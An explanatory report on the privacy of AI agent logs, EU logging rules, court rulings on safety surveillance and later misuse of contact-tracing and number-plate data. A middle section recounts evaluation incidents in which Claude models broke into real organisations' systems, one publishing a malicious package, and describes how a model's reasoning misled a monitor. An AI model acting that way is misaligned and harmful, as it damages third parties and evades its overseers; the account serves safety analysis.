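The gap also affects bystanders. If a doctor summarises a patient's notes through a hospital account with zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy, but if the doctor pastes them into a personal account, the provider stores them under its consumer terms. The patient may never find out which account the doctor used.

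## Records of AI agents and the people who appear in them

A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot at least decides what to share. An AI agent with access to the doctor's email finds material for itself, so its records can include people the doctor never thought about. Companies keep these records, usually called logs or transcripts, because an agent can do damage while nobody is watching, and a log may be the only way to find out what it did.

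### What goes into a log

In an AI agent, a language model receives an instruction, reasons in writing about what to do first, and issues a tool call, a command to another program, such as a search of the inbox for unpaid invoices. The model uses each result to choose the next step. A full log contains the instruction, the reasoning, every tool call and result, any files the agent opened, and the final output. Some agents can also view the user's screen and move the cursor, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. If the log includes screenshots, it also records whatever else was open on the screen.

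Most bystanders enter the log through tool results. The model needs the text of an email to judge whether it's urgent, so a record of what the model received contains a copy of the email. The record may contain several copies, because the software usually resends earlier material to the model at each step. If an agent opens an email at the third of ten steps, the text goes into the seven later requests, and a system that stores every request in full stores the email seven times. Deleting the email from the inbox leaves those copies in place.

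An agent may also have a working memory, where it saves facts for later tasks. The AEPD treats this memory separately from the log, which exists so that people can investigate faults and attacks. It warns that when an organisation uses one language model for several purposes, the model's logs combine personal data from all of them, possibly including data about people unconnected to any of the tasks.

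### An office inbox

Suppose a housing association gives an agent access to a shared inbox. Each morning an employee asks it to sort the new messages and draft replies. One tenant writes that her rent will be late because her son is in hospital. She attaches a letter from his doctor and copies in her social worker. The agent reads the email and the letter, looks up the tenant's payment history, checks a colleague's calendar for a free appointment, and drafts a reply for the employee to approve.

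| Person | What enters the log | Used the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Instructions, changes to the draft, time of approval | Yes |
| Tenant | Email, address, payment history | No |
| Son | Name, illness, hospital | No |
| Doctor | Name, contact details, medical opinion | No |
| Social worker | Name, email address, connection to the family | No |
| Colleague | Appointments that week | No |

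So a single email has put five bystanders in the log. The association's IT administrators can probably read the log, and managers may too. If the association bought the agent from a software company, that company's support staff may have access, and the model's provider may keep a copy under its own retention terms. The calendar and the payment database may also keep records of what the agent looked up. A court could order any of these organisations to hand over what they hold.

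The son can ask to see or erase his data under European law, but he would first have to know that the log exists. The association would then have to find every copy. Linklaters, a law firm, concludes from the Spanish guidance that organisations need to know clearly which memories, logs and outside services hold personal data.

The association can avoid some of this by limiting what the agent fetches. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Asking the organiser about that one name avoids downloading the list, which would expose every guest. The housing agent could likewise query the database only for whether the tenant is behind with her rent, without retrieving years of payments. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, set out early views on agents in January 2026. In its summary of those views, the law firm Burges Salmon advises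 restricting an agent's access to the data its task requires. But the agent has to read an email to find out that it mentions a child's illness, so this approach works better for databases than for correspondence.

### How stored transcripts exposed four break-ins

The best evidence for keeping records of what AI agents do comes from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within a day or so it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden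 information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement hadn't noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without the transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the July search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

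The transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation of the incidents. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in its September assessment, after staff had replayed parts of the transcripts. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Staff showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run itself.

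Staff also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish its task. A list of tool calls and web addresses might have been enough to find the break-in, but staff needed the full text for these experiments.

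METR (2026), which investigated the OpenAI incident, also wrote that access to broader sets of transcripts had greatly strengthened its report. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators to get complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing such incidents.

Anthropic therefore used stored transcripts to find and understand these incidents, but the transcripts didn't prevent any harm at the time. The earliest of the three incidents it found in July dated from April. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented them all, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software the company has since built that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's new live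 monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it tried them on the incidents. A live check like this doesn't need a long-term archive, although Anthropic needed stored transcripts to test it.

Recording more text can also mislead the software that searches it. One of Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. Records of an agent's actions are safer evidence than the agent's explanations for them.

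It is hard to draw conclusions about offices from these incidents, because the case for keeping everything is much stronger for hacking tests. A hacking test is unusually dangerous and should involve no bystanders, so keeping a full transcript normally doesn't reduce anyone's privacy. These tests were an exception, since in one incident the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. An agent that sorts email will usually make less serious mistakes, and nearly every page of its log is about somebody who never used it.

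### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using it. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

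Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use the systems have a matching duty for the logs they control (datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog).

The housing association's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications generally would. Its logs would hold the details of every applicant, including those the employer never interviewed. The law firm Prettys lists such screening among the workplace uses that the ICO says are already in development or early deployment.

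This duty leaves room for data minimisation, because the Act requires a record of relevant events but doesn't require the full text of everything the system read. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people's faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when the system ran, which database it used, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list doesn't include faces that produced no match. A provider could design an agent's log in the same way, keeping full content only for steps where something went wrong.

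The Spanish guidance supports this reading. The AEPD wants organisations to store the minimum an agent needs to operate and, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, endorses clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. But a company may fear gaps in its logs during an investigation more than a complaint about excessive storage. If so, it is likely to keep too much unless regulators specify more precisely which events an agent has to record.

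### From checking the agent to judging the worker

The employee at the housing association approves each reply before the agent sends it. To find out whether this check works, the association needs to know how long she spends on each draft and how often she changes one. If she approves 60 drafts in two minutes, she can't be reading them. But the same figures show when she started work, how fast she is and when she took a break. Her instructions to the agent may reveal that she didn't understand a tenancy rule.

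Removing her from the log would make it harder to tell whether anyone was supervising the agent. For remote biometric systems, the AI Act requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. The AEPD says that logs can protect people by making every action traceable and deterring abuse, but that they can also turn into "hyper-surveillance" of the agent's users.

Using these figures to rank staff could make the agent less safe. Suppose one employee approves every draft immediately, while another takes an hour and corrects a third of them. A manager who looks only at speed will reward the first, and the second will learn to stop checking. Staff who dislike being measured may also paste tenants' emails into a personal chatbot account, where the association has no log.

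An employer sometimes has good reason to look at an individual's log entries, for instance if somebody has used the agent to copy customer files. The log can also protect a worker by proving that the agent, not the worker, sent a letter to the wrong address.

European data protection authorities rarely accept employees' consent to monitoring, because people who depend on an employer can't easily refuse. Companies therefore usually rely on legitimate interest. The AEPD accepts this basis for an agent's security processing if it is necessary and proportional. Using the same data to rank staff is a different purpose, so the employer would have to justify it separately and tell staff beforehand. Freshfields points out that the duty to inform, as the AEPD describes it, covers employees who use an agent as well as the people whose data it handles. An employer that bought AI software to evaluate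 staff from an agent's logs would probably also be using a high-risk system under the AI Act, and that system would need its own logs.

### Ways to narrow the record

Redaction removes personal details before storage. Software could replace the tenant's name with a consistent label such as "Tenant 14", so a reviewer could still see if the agent had sent her letter to somebody else. This works less well on free text, since a neighbour might recognise the family from the son's illness alone. Redacting too much can also hide the fault. One Claude model attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target, and a reviewer couldn't have seen that the names matched if software had masked company names and web addresses. It therefore makes more sense to mask details about people than details about systems. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions,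 and in July it said it couldn't release the others because it had to protect the organisations affected.

Short retention protects bystanders better, but if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the April runs before it began searching in July. Deleting them after six months, the AI Act's minimum retention period, would have removed the January incident before August. An office could keep the full text for a few weeks and a bare list of actions, with times and recipients, for longer. That would probably be enough for most complaints about a misdirected email.

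Sampling means keeping or reviewing only some runs. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The three incidents it found that month involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Sampling works much better for common faults. If the housing agent misfiled one email in 20, a random sample of 100 emails would almost certainly include some of the mistakes.

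The last option is to store the full log but let people open it only after an alert. OpenAI's system for business customers is stricter, since its own staff can't read the content even then. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first automatic check ruled out about 98%. But if the monitor fails to raise an alert, nobody reads the evidence. That would probably have happened with Mythos 5 if access had depended on the monitor that its reasoning misled.

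The housing association could sensibly combine live checks on what the agent sends with two kinds of records. It would keep the full text for a few weeks, which staff could open only after an alert or a complaint, and keep a record of actions alone for longer. The alerts should respond to what the agent does, such as emailing an address outside the conversation, and never to how quickly the employee works. Reviewing a small random sample would catch some of what the alerts miss. Tests of an agent's hacking ability justify keeping full transcripts for much longer, if the company removes any outsiders' data it finds in them.

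## How courts have judged surveillance done for safety

A judge ruling on the housing association's logs would find few precedents about AI agents but many about cameras, phone records and face scans. In most of those older cases, the judges accepted that whoever ran the surveillance had a genuine safety reason, and the dispute was about whether they had collected too much data, kept it too long or passed it to the wrong people.

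### A camera under the eaves

For several years, unknown people had attacked František Ryneš's family in the Czech Republic and broken the windows of their house. In October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and it recorded over old video when the disk was full. Within two days somebody broke another window with a catapult, and the video helped identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal. The Czech data protection office then fined Ryneš, partly because he had recorded the suspect on a public path without consent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

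EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, such as keeping an address book. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided that the exemption doesn't cover a camera that films even part of a public space. In the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the court did not decide whether Ryneš, the camera's owner, had broken the law. It said Czech judges could still consider his interest in protecting his family. So a householder with a good safety reason still has to justify filming bystanders, much as a company does.

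### Cameras after a card lock failed

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how to judge a safety justification for surveillance in *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019). Vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift in a Romanian block of flats, and thieves had broken into several apartments. The owners' association installed an intercom and a magnetic card entry system, but the thefts continued. The association then put cameras at the front of the building, in the hallway and in the lift. One owner, identified as TK, sued to have them removed.

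The association relied on legitimate interest, the same legal basis that Waymo uses for much of its European footage. The court set three conditions:

1. The interest must be real when the filming happens, not hypothetical. But nobody has to wait for a first burglary.
2. The filming must be strictly necessary, so no less intrusive measure could reasonably protect people and property as effectively.
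3. The rights of the people filmed must not outweigh the interest. Judges should consider how sensitive the data is, how many people can see it and what those filmed could reasonably expect.

The failed card system was good evidence that filming was necessary, but the association also had to consider whether it could film only at night, or block or blur areas it didn't need to watch. The court left the final decision to the Romanian judges, though it indicated that the association seemed to have taken proportionality into account.

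In *Video surveillance in flats and data protection law*, Woods (2019) called the ruling far from ground-breaking and noted that the law on private surveillance was less developed than the law on state surveillance. Still, the ruling's questions are concrete enough to apply to AI companies. A company that wants to store a month of prompts could fairly be asked what it tried first, why that failed and whether it could store less. The first condition also helps companies, because it lets them guard against a serious cyberattack before one has happened.

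### Hidden cameras at the tills

In 2009 a supermarket near Barcelona recorded losses of more than €82,000 in five months. The manager told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the doors, but not about the hidden ones above the tills. The hidden cameras filmed employees stealing goods and helping customers and colleagues steal. The store dismissed 14 people, and five of them took Spain to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU.

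The employer in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) was a private company, so the question was whether the Spanish courts had properly protected the workers' private lives. The judges listed six things for national courts to weigh: whether staff knew about the cameras, how far the monitoring went, the reasons for it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the employer did with the results, and what safeguards staff had. A smaller panel had found a violation in 2018. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 14 votes to three, according to the Finnish Bar Association's *EIT* (2019).

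The hidden cameras covered only the till area, which was open to the public, and the filming stopped after ten days, when the store had found the people responsible. Only three people watched the recordings before the workers learned of them, and the store used the footage only to trace and discipline the thieves. The size of the losses suggested that several employees were working together, so warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The court added that the "slightest suspicion" of theft would not have been enough to justify hidden cameras.

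The dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, objected that the Spanish courts had never examined the employer's failure to warn staff, although national law required a warning. This objection is serious because a duty to tell people about cameras does little to protect them if courts can ignore it. The majority also conceded that the Spanish courts could have looked harder for less intrusive methods. For example, the till receipts showed many cancelled purchases, and an audit of those might have identified a few suspicious tills to film, although it would not have proved who took what.

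### Everyone's phone records

The Court of Justice has been much stricter about surveillance of whole populations. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of messages, for between six months and two years. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime but struck the directive down because it went further than necessary. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. It set no objective limits on which officials could use the records and didn't require a court or independent body to approve their requests.

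Several governments kept similar laws of their own, and the court had to return to the subject repeatedly:

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016) | States may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, but may target particular people or places |
| La Quadrature du Net (2020) | States may order general storage for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, if a court or independent body can review the order |
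| SpaceNet (2022) | Germany may not require general storage even for four weeks (location data) or ten weeks (other traffic data), because this can still reveal a detailed picture of someone's life |
| La Quadrature du Net (2024) | States may require general storage of IP addresses to fight even ordinary crime, if companies store them in a way that prevents such a picture |

The head of Germany's federal police wants IP addresses stored for three months for use in child abuse cases, and the 2024 ruling makes that more likely. The ruling also shows that the court accepts some rules that cover everyone, depending on how much the stored data can reveal.

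These rulings have the same drawback as limiting message scanning to suspects, since police may not yet know whom to suspect. Irish prosecutors used stored phone data to help convict Graham Dwyer of a murder that investigators began to solve a year after the victim disappeared. Ruling on his challenge in 2022, the Court of Justice refused to treat even very serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. The Irish courts later upheld his conviction, but in the next case the phone company may have deleted the records before investigators need them. The Court of Justice accepts this drawback because the alternative is to keep a record of everyone's movements and contacts in case someone becomes a suspect. In Podchasov, the European Court of Human Rights similarly rejected weakening encryption for everyone to reach a few suspects.

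### Faces scanned and deleted at once

Bystanders have a weaker case if the system deletes their data immediately, as the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) shows. South Wales Police used facial recognition at about 50 public events and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software measured each face and compared the measurements with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. If nothing matched, it deleted the face and the measurements at once, and no officer saw them. Police kept the ordinary video for 31 days.

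Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, had been near the cameras twice. On a Cardiff shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and police made two arrests. At a defence exhibition, it correctly recognised one person, who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's event. Bridges lost in the lower court, but won on three of his five grounds on appeal:

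| Bridges's argument | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The law gave police too much freedom | Succeeded | Officers could largely decide who went on the watchlist and where to use the cameras |
| The scanning was disproportionate | Failed | The possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| The police's assessment of privacy risks was inadequate | Succeeded | It wrongly assumed that the scanning complied with the right to private life |
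| The police lacked a proper policy document for sensitive data | Failed | The lower court had no need to decide this, since the requirement began after both events |
| The police neglected their duty to consider discrimination | Succeeded | They had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex |

One watchlist category, people "where intelligence is required", could have included anyone who interested the police. The Court of Appeal noted that it had seen no clear evidence that this software was biased, but the police lost on discrimination because they hadn't checked whether it was.

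None of these three victories required police to scan fewer people. The police could meet the court's objections with clearer rules, a better risk assessment and tests for bias. Bridges's challenge to the scanning itself failed, in large part because of instant deletion. The judges called deletion without human observation "crucial" and hoped that the police would make it a firm requirement instead of just describing it in a policy.

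British courts ask whether a milder measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising the objective". This wording seems to favour milder options more than the EU test does, since an option can qualify even if it works slightly less well. Bridges's lawyers didn't argue that point on appeal, and instead argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The court replied that an impact with very little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

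That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rulings on phone records, where the number of innocent people affected was central. It also leaves out risks that grow with the number of people scanned. The police's procedure allowed a false alert rate of up to one in 1,000. If that means one in 1,000 faces, 500,000 scans could produce 500 false alerts, and officers might wrongly stop some of those people. However, the judges said that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider everyone affected.

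The judges also accepted anticipated benefits, and police now have results from much larger trials. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). One arrest led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender. But a trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). A court that weighed the benefits at each location might therefore approve the cameras in Croydon and reject them at the stations. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants police to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated.

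### When safety replaces a warrant

American courts begin with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect the search to find evidence of a crime. Under the "special needs" doctrine, the government can search without a warrant, and sometimes without suspecting anyone in particular, if it has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would be impractical. Judges then weigh the public need against the intrusion.

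In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to approve alcohol and drug tests for rail workers. Regulators had found that alcohol or drugs played a part in at least 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983, which killed 25 people. Their rules required blood and urine tests after major accidents and allowed railways to test workers who broke certain safety rules.

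The Court upheld the rules by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a worker's body breaks down alcohol while an investigator waits for a warrant, and that an impaired worker can cause a disaster before a supervisor notices anything wrong. Rail workers also expect less privacy because their industry is heavily regulated for safety. Most importantly, the rules were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute workers. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the Court was letting an urgent problem erode the protection against searches without individual suspicion. The majority left open whether routinely giving results to prosecutors would show that the safety purpose was a pretext.

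Ferguson v. City of Charleston (2001) concerned a public hospital in South Carolina that tested the urine of some pregnant patients for cocaine, under a policy it had developed with police and prosecutors. Women who tested positive could be arrested, and ten who were arrested sued. The city said it wanted to protect mothers and babies by getting the women into treatment.

The Court ruled against the city by six votes to three. The immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence for the police, even if the ultimate goal was treatment, and the hospital used the threat of arrest to pressure patients. A wider social aim was not enough to bring the tests under the special needs doctrine, since almost any police search has one. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the doctors had a genuine medical purpose. The ruling applied to tests designed to collect evidence against patients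 and did not stop hospitals from reporting evidence they come across during ordinary care.

These two cases would matter if American regulators required cars to detect drunk drivers. A car that refused to start and then deleted the reading would be much like the rail tests, while one that automatically sent the reading to the police would be more like what the Charleston hospital did.

### Where people have been

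Ferguson concerned a test that collected new evidence, but police often want data that a company already holds. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the FBI obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere and that the records cover everybody, so police can look back at the movements of a person they didn't suspect at the time.

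Three years later, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to aircraft that had photographed about 90% of Baltimore during the day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, and the operator kept the images for 45 days to help police investigate murders, shootings and robberies. The court ruled by eight votes to seven that police could not use this data without a warrant, because analysts could identify people by following their pixels home and combining the images with other records. The dissenters emphasised the city's very high murder rate and thought that police should be able to try the system. The ruling suggests that blurring faces may not keep people anonymous, since a fleet of driverless cars that could connect its sightings of the same person across a city could identify them without a picture of their face.

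The newest decision, the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerned a much shorter period. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for every phone that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Google first gave police anonymous locations, then two hours of movements for a smaller group, and finally the identities of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

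The Court voted six to three to reject the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily. Google recorded a location about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres, and even a short period of this data can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

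The decision doesn't ban geofence warrants. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this one was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The decision also may not help bystanders much, because the Court compared location history to a private journal that the user keeps on Google's servers. A record of a Waymo passenger's trips might fit that description, but a pedestrian has no such connection to the video a passing car takes of them.

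### What decided these cases

Courts asked for evidence of danger more often than for evidence that surveillance would reduce it. The Romanian flats had a history of thefts, the supermarket had stock losses, and American regulators had a list of rail accidents. None of the judgments depended on a measured fall in thefts or crashes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's examples of misuse might therefore be enough to show a genuine interest in monitoring, but not a need to store data for a month.

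Whether a less intrusive option existed mattered most in the EU cases. But in Skinner, the US Supreme Court said that a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive method exists. A person asking a court to compare raw street footage with footage that uses synthetic faces would probably do better under EU data protection law than under the Fourth Amendment.

Time limits did more to justify surveillance in court when they ended it than when they only deleted old records. The supermarket switched its cameras off after ten days, whereas the German phone law would have required indefinite collection of everyone's data, with each record deleted after ten weeks. A 30-day limit on stored prompts is like the German law because it deletes old records without ending the collection, though it affects only one company's customers.

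Police involvement was decisive in Ferguson, but the Court of Justice raised no objection when Ryneš gave his video to the police. The cases differ because the hospital in Ferguson had worked with the police to design tests that would collect evidence against its own patients, while Ryneš was the victim of the crime he had recorded. By that reasoning, Waymo has a better case for giving police a clip of a crash than for searching its archive for a suspect who happened to walk past one of its cars.

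### Private companies and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment wouldn't apply to most of the companies in the earlier cases because, as the court repeated in *Chatrie*, its purpose is to protect people against arbitrary invasions by "governmental officials". A private company can generally collect data without a warrant, and if it reports a user on its own initiative, as OpenAI does, the report usually isn't a government search. Americans must then rely on privacy statutes, contracts and company promises. In Europe, data protection law applies to companies directly, and *López Ribalda* shows that states also have a duty to protect people from private surveillance.

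In the United States, the Fourth Amendment can apply to private surveillance if the government becomes involved. Some of the tests in Skinner were optional, and private railways carried them out, but the Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had encouraged the testing and wanted access to the results. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), another federal appeals court treated NCMEC, the clearing house for child abuse reports, as part of the government or its agent. The court decided that NCMEC's analyst had conducted a search by opening a user's email and all four attachments, although the email provider had found a hash match for only one.

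A US law that ordered companies to scan every message could therefore backfire. If judges decided that the companies were searching on the government's behalf, defendants could argue that the scans needed a warrant and that courts should exclude the evidence. Voluntary scanning largely avoids this problem, but it lets the company decide whom to watch and how closely without needing a judge's approval.

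## Later uses of safety data and who gains power from it

Courts can rule only on the uses they know about, and people often find new uses for safety data after collection has begun. Past cases are better evidence of how such data will be used than companies' privacy policies or the common assumption among critics of surveillance that function creep is inevitable. In each of the five cases below, an organisation told people how it would use or delete their data, and somebody then used it differently or tried to.

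### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Phones with the app, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and stored encrypted records of these encounters for 25 days. They didn't record locations. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, credits TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

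In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data was "purely for contact tracing, period", according to MustShareNews. But police had already asked for some of it in May, during a murder investigation. Tan (2021), a junior minister, later told parliament that police got nothing useful because the suspect didn't have the app on his phone.

The public learned on 4 January 2021 that police could obtain TraceTogether data, when the government answered a parliamentary question. The programme changed its privacy statement the same day, GPB reported. Singapore's criminal procedure code (CPC) lets police order anyone to produce data, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," said Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*. By then 78% of residents had joined. The opposition leader,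 Singh (2021), said sign-ups had reportedly reached the government's 70% target only two weeks before the disclosure. He added that some people suspected officials of keeping quiet until the target was met, but he offered no proof that they had.

Parliament passed a law in February that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misuse the data face up to two years in prison. Balakrishnan argued that holding the police back in such cases would be "unconscionable", and gave the example of a kidnapped child's token (Malay Mail, 2021). Singh doubted that police needed the data and preferred the original promise, but his party supported the law because it narrowed the power that police already had.

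In April 2022 the home affairs minister, Shanmugam (2022), said that police had still requested the data only for the murder case. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the law worked. Police had made one request in the app's first ten months or so, and at that rate there was about a one in four chance of seeing none in the next 14 months even without the law. The government deleted all the remaining data except that from the murder case by 1 February 2024, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Police will keep the murder case data indefinitely in case someone challenges the outcome.

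Few people left the programme over the broken promise. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, counted 1,155 requests to leave among 4.9 million users by the end of April. But The Vibes reported that the government had decided to make TraceTogether compulsory for entering places such as malls, so people who left could be kept out of them. Singh had heard of people who turned off Bluetooth once they were inside, which would have made the app useless but would not have counted as a request to leave.

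### Luca in Germany

Germany banned the use of contact-tracing data for other purposes before its best-known case of such use. Restaurants had to record their guests so that health offices could trace infections. Some guests signed in as Mickey Mouse or Wilma Flintstone because they feared that other authorities would see the lists, and this made contact tracing less effective. In November 2020 parliament therefore reserved the data for infection control, according to Sächsisches Staatsministerium der Justiz (2020), the justice ministry of Saxony, which had proposed the rule.

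Luca, a private company's app, replaced the paper lists in many places. It recorded which venue a guest visited and for how long, and kept personal details encrypted unless the health office and the venue both agreed to unlock them (DW, *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app*, 2022). In November 2021, a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Investigators asked the health office for the guests' details, and the office obtained 21 people's data, reportedly by simulating an infection. Police then questioned those people as possible witnesses.

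After the press reported the case in January 2022, the Mainz prosecutors apologised and said they had acted without a legal basis, according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). The state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), called the law unambiguous and opened proceedings. Luca's operator said police often asked it for data and that it routinely refused.

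Two months later the prosecutors' superiors disagreed with both of them. Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), the state's justice ministry, reported that the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the file and found the access lawful, for reasons the minister would give only in a closed session. The office also approved police use of paper guest lists in two cases of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft, because the crimes were serious. It objected only in the case of a man who had insulted a waitress. The prosecutors treated the statute as a reason to weigh privacy against the crime, although the commissioner had read it as a ban.

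The matter was settled in practice when data collection ended. The state cancelled its Luca contract, the rules on collecting guests' details lapsed in March 2022, and the minister said nobody needed to fear misuse of data that was no longer being collected. The state gave up little, because its health offices had each used Luca for between zero and five tracings from April to October 2021, according to a statement published by the state parliament, Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz. Infections were low for much of that time, however.

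Germany also had a less intrusive option in the federal government's Corona-Warn-App. It used a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchange random codes and check on the device whether any came from an infected person. 9to5Mac (2022) noted in its coverage of the Mainz case that the system doesn't track users' locations and sends the government nothing without the user's permission. Police couldn't have obtained a guest list from the app, but health officials couldn't use it to phone guests either, so they had to rely on people to act on a warning.

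### Flock's number-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. The company usually says that the cameras help catch car thieves and other criminals, and that each customer controls its own data. The software immediately compares each plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles that police are looking for. It also stores the sighting, by default for 30 days, and a police department can let other departments across the country search its records.

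In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained a log of searches from police in Danville, Illinois. The log showed that local officers around the country had run searches for ICE, the federal immigration agency, which had no contract with Flock. Stanley (2025) wrote in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that the sharing "shouldn't have been surprising", since ICE had used a competitor's system years earlier.

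Flock responded by pausing its pilot projects with federal agencies and adding filters for searches that mention immigration. The filters are easy to avoid. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, the ACLU's Chad Marlow said officers had given "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL" as reasons for a search. Flock still stresses that it has no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, but ICE doesn't need one if a local officer will run the search. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE and that their help can include Flock data.

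Some of these searches are lawful, and many Americans want local police to help enforce immigration law. But a town that bought cameras to find stolen cars may never have decided to help with that enforcement. About three dozen members of Congress complained to ICE in late October 2026, and some cities have covered their cameras with rubbish bags, as Techdirt's *Flock stories* describes. Neither response has stopped the searches nationally.

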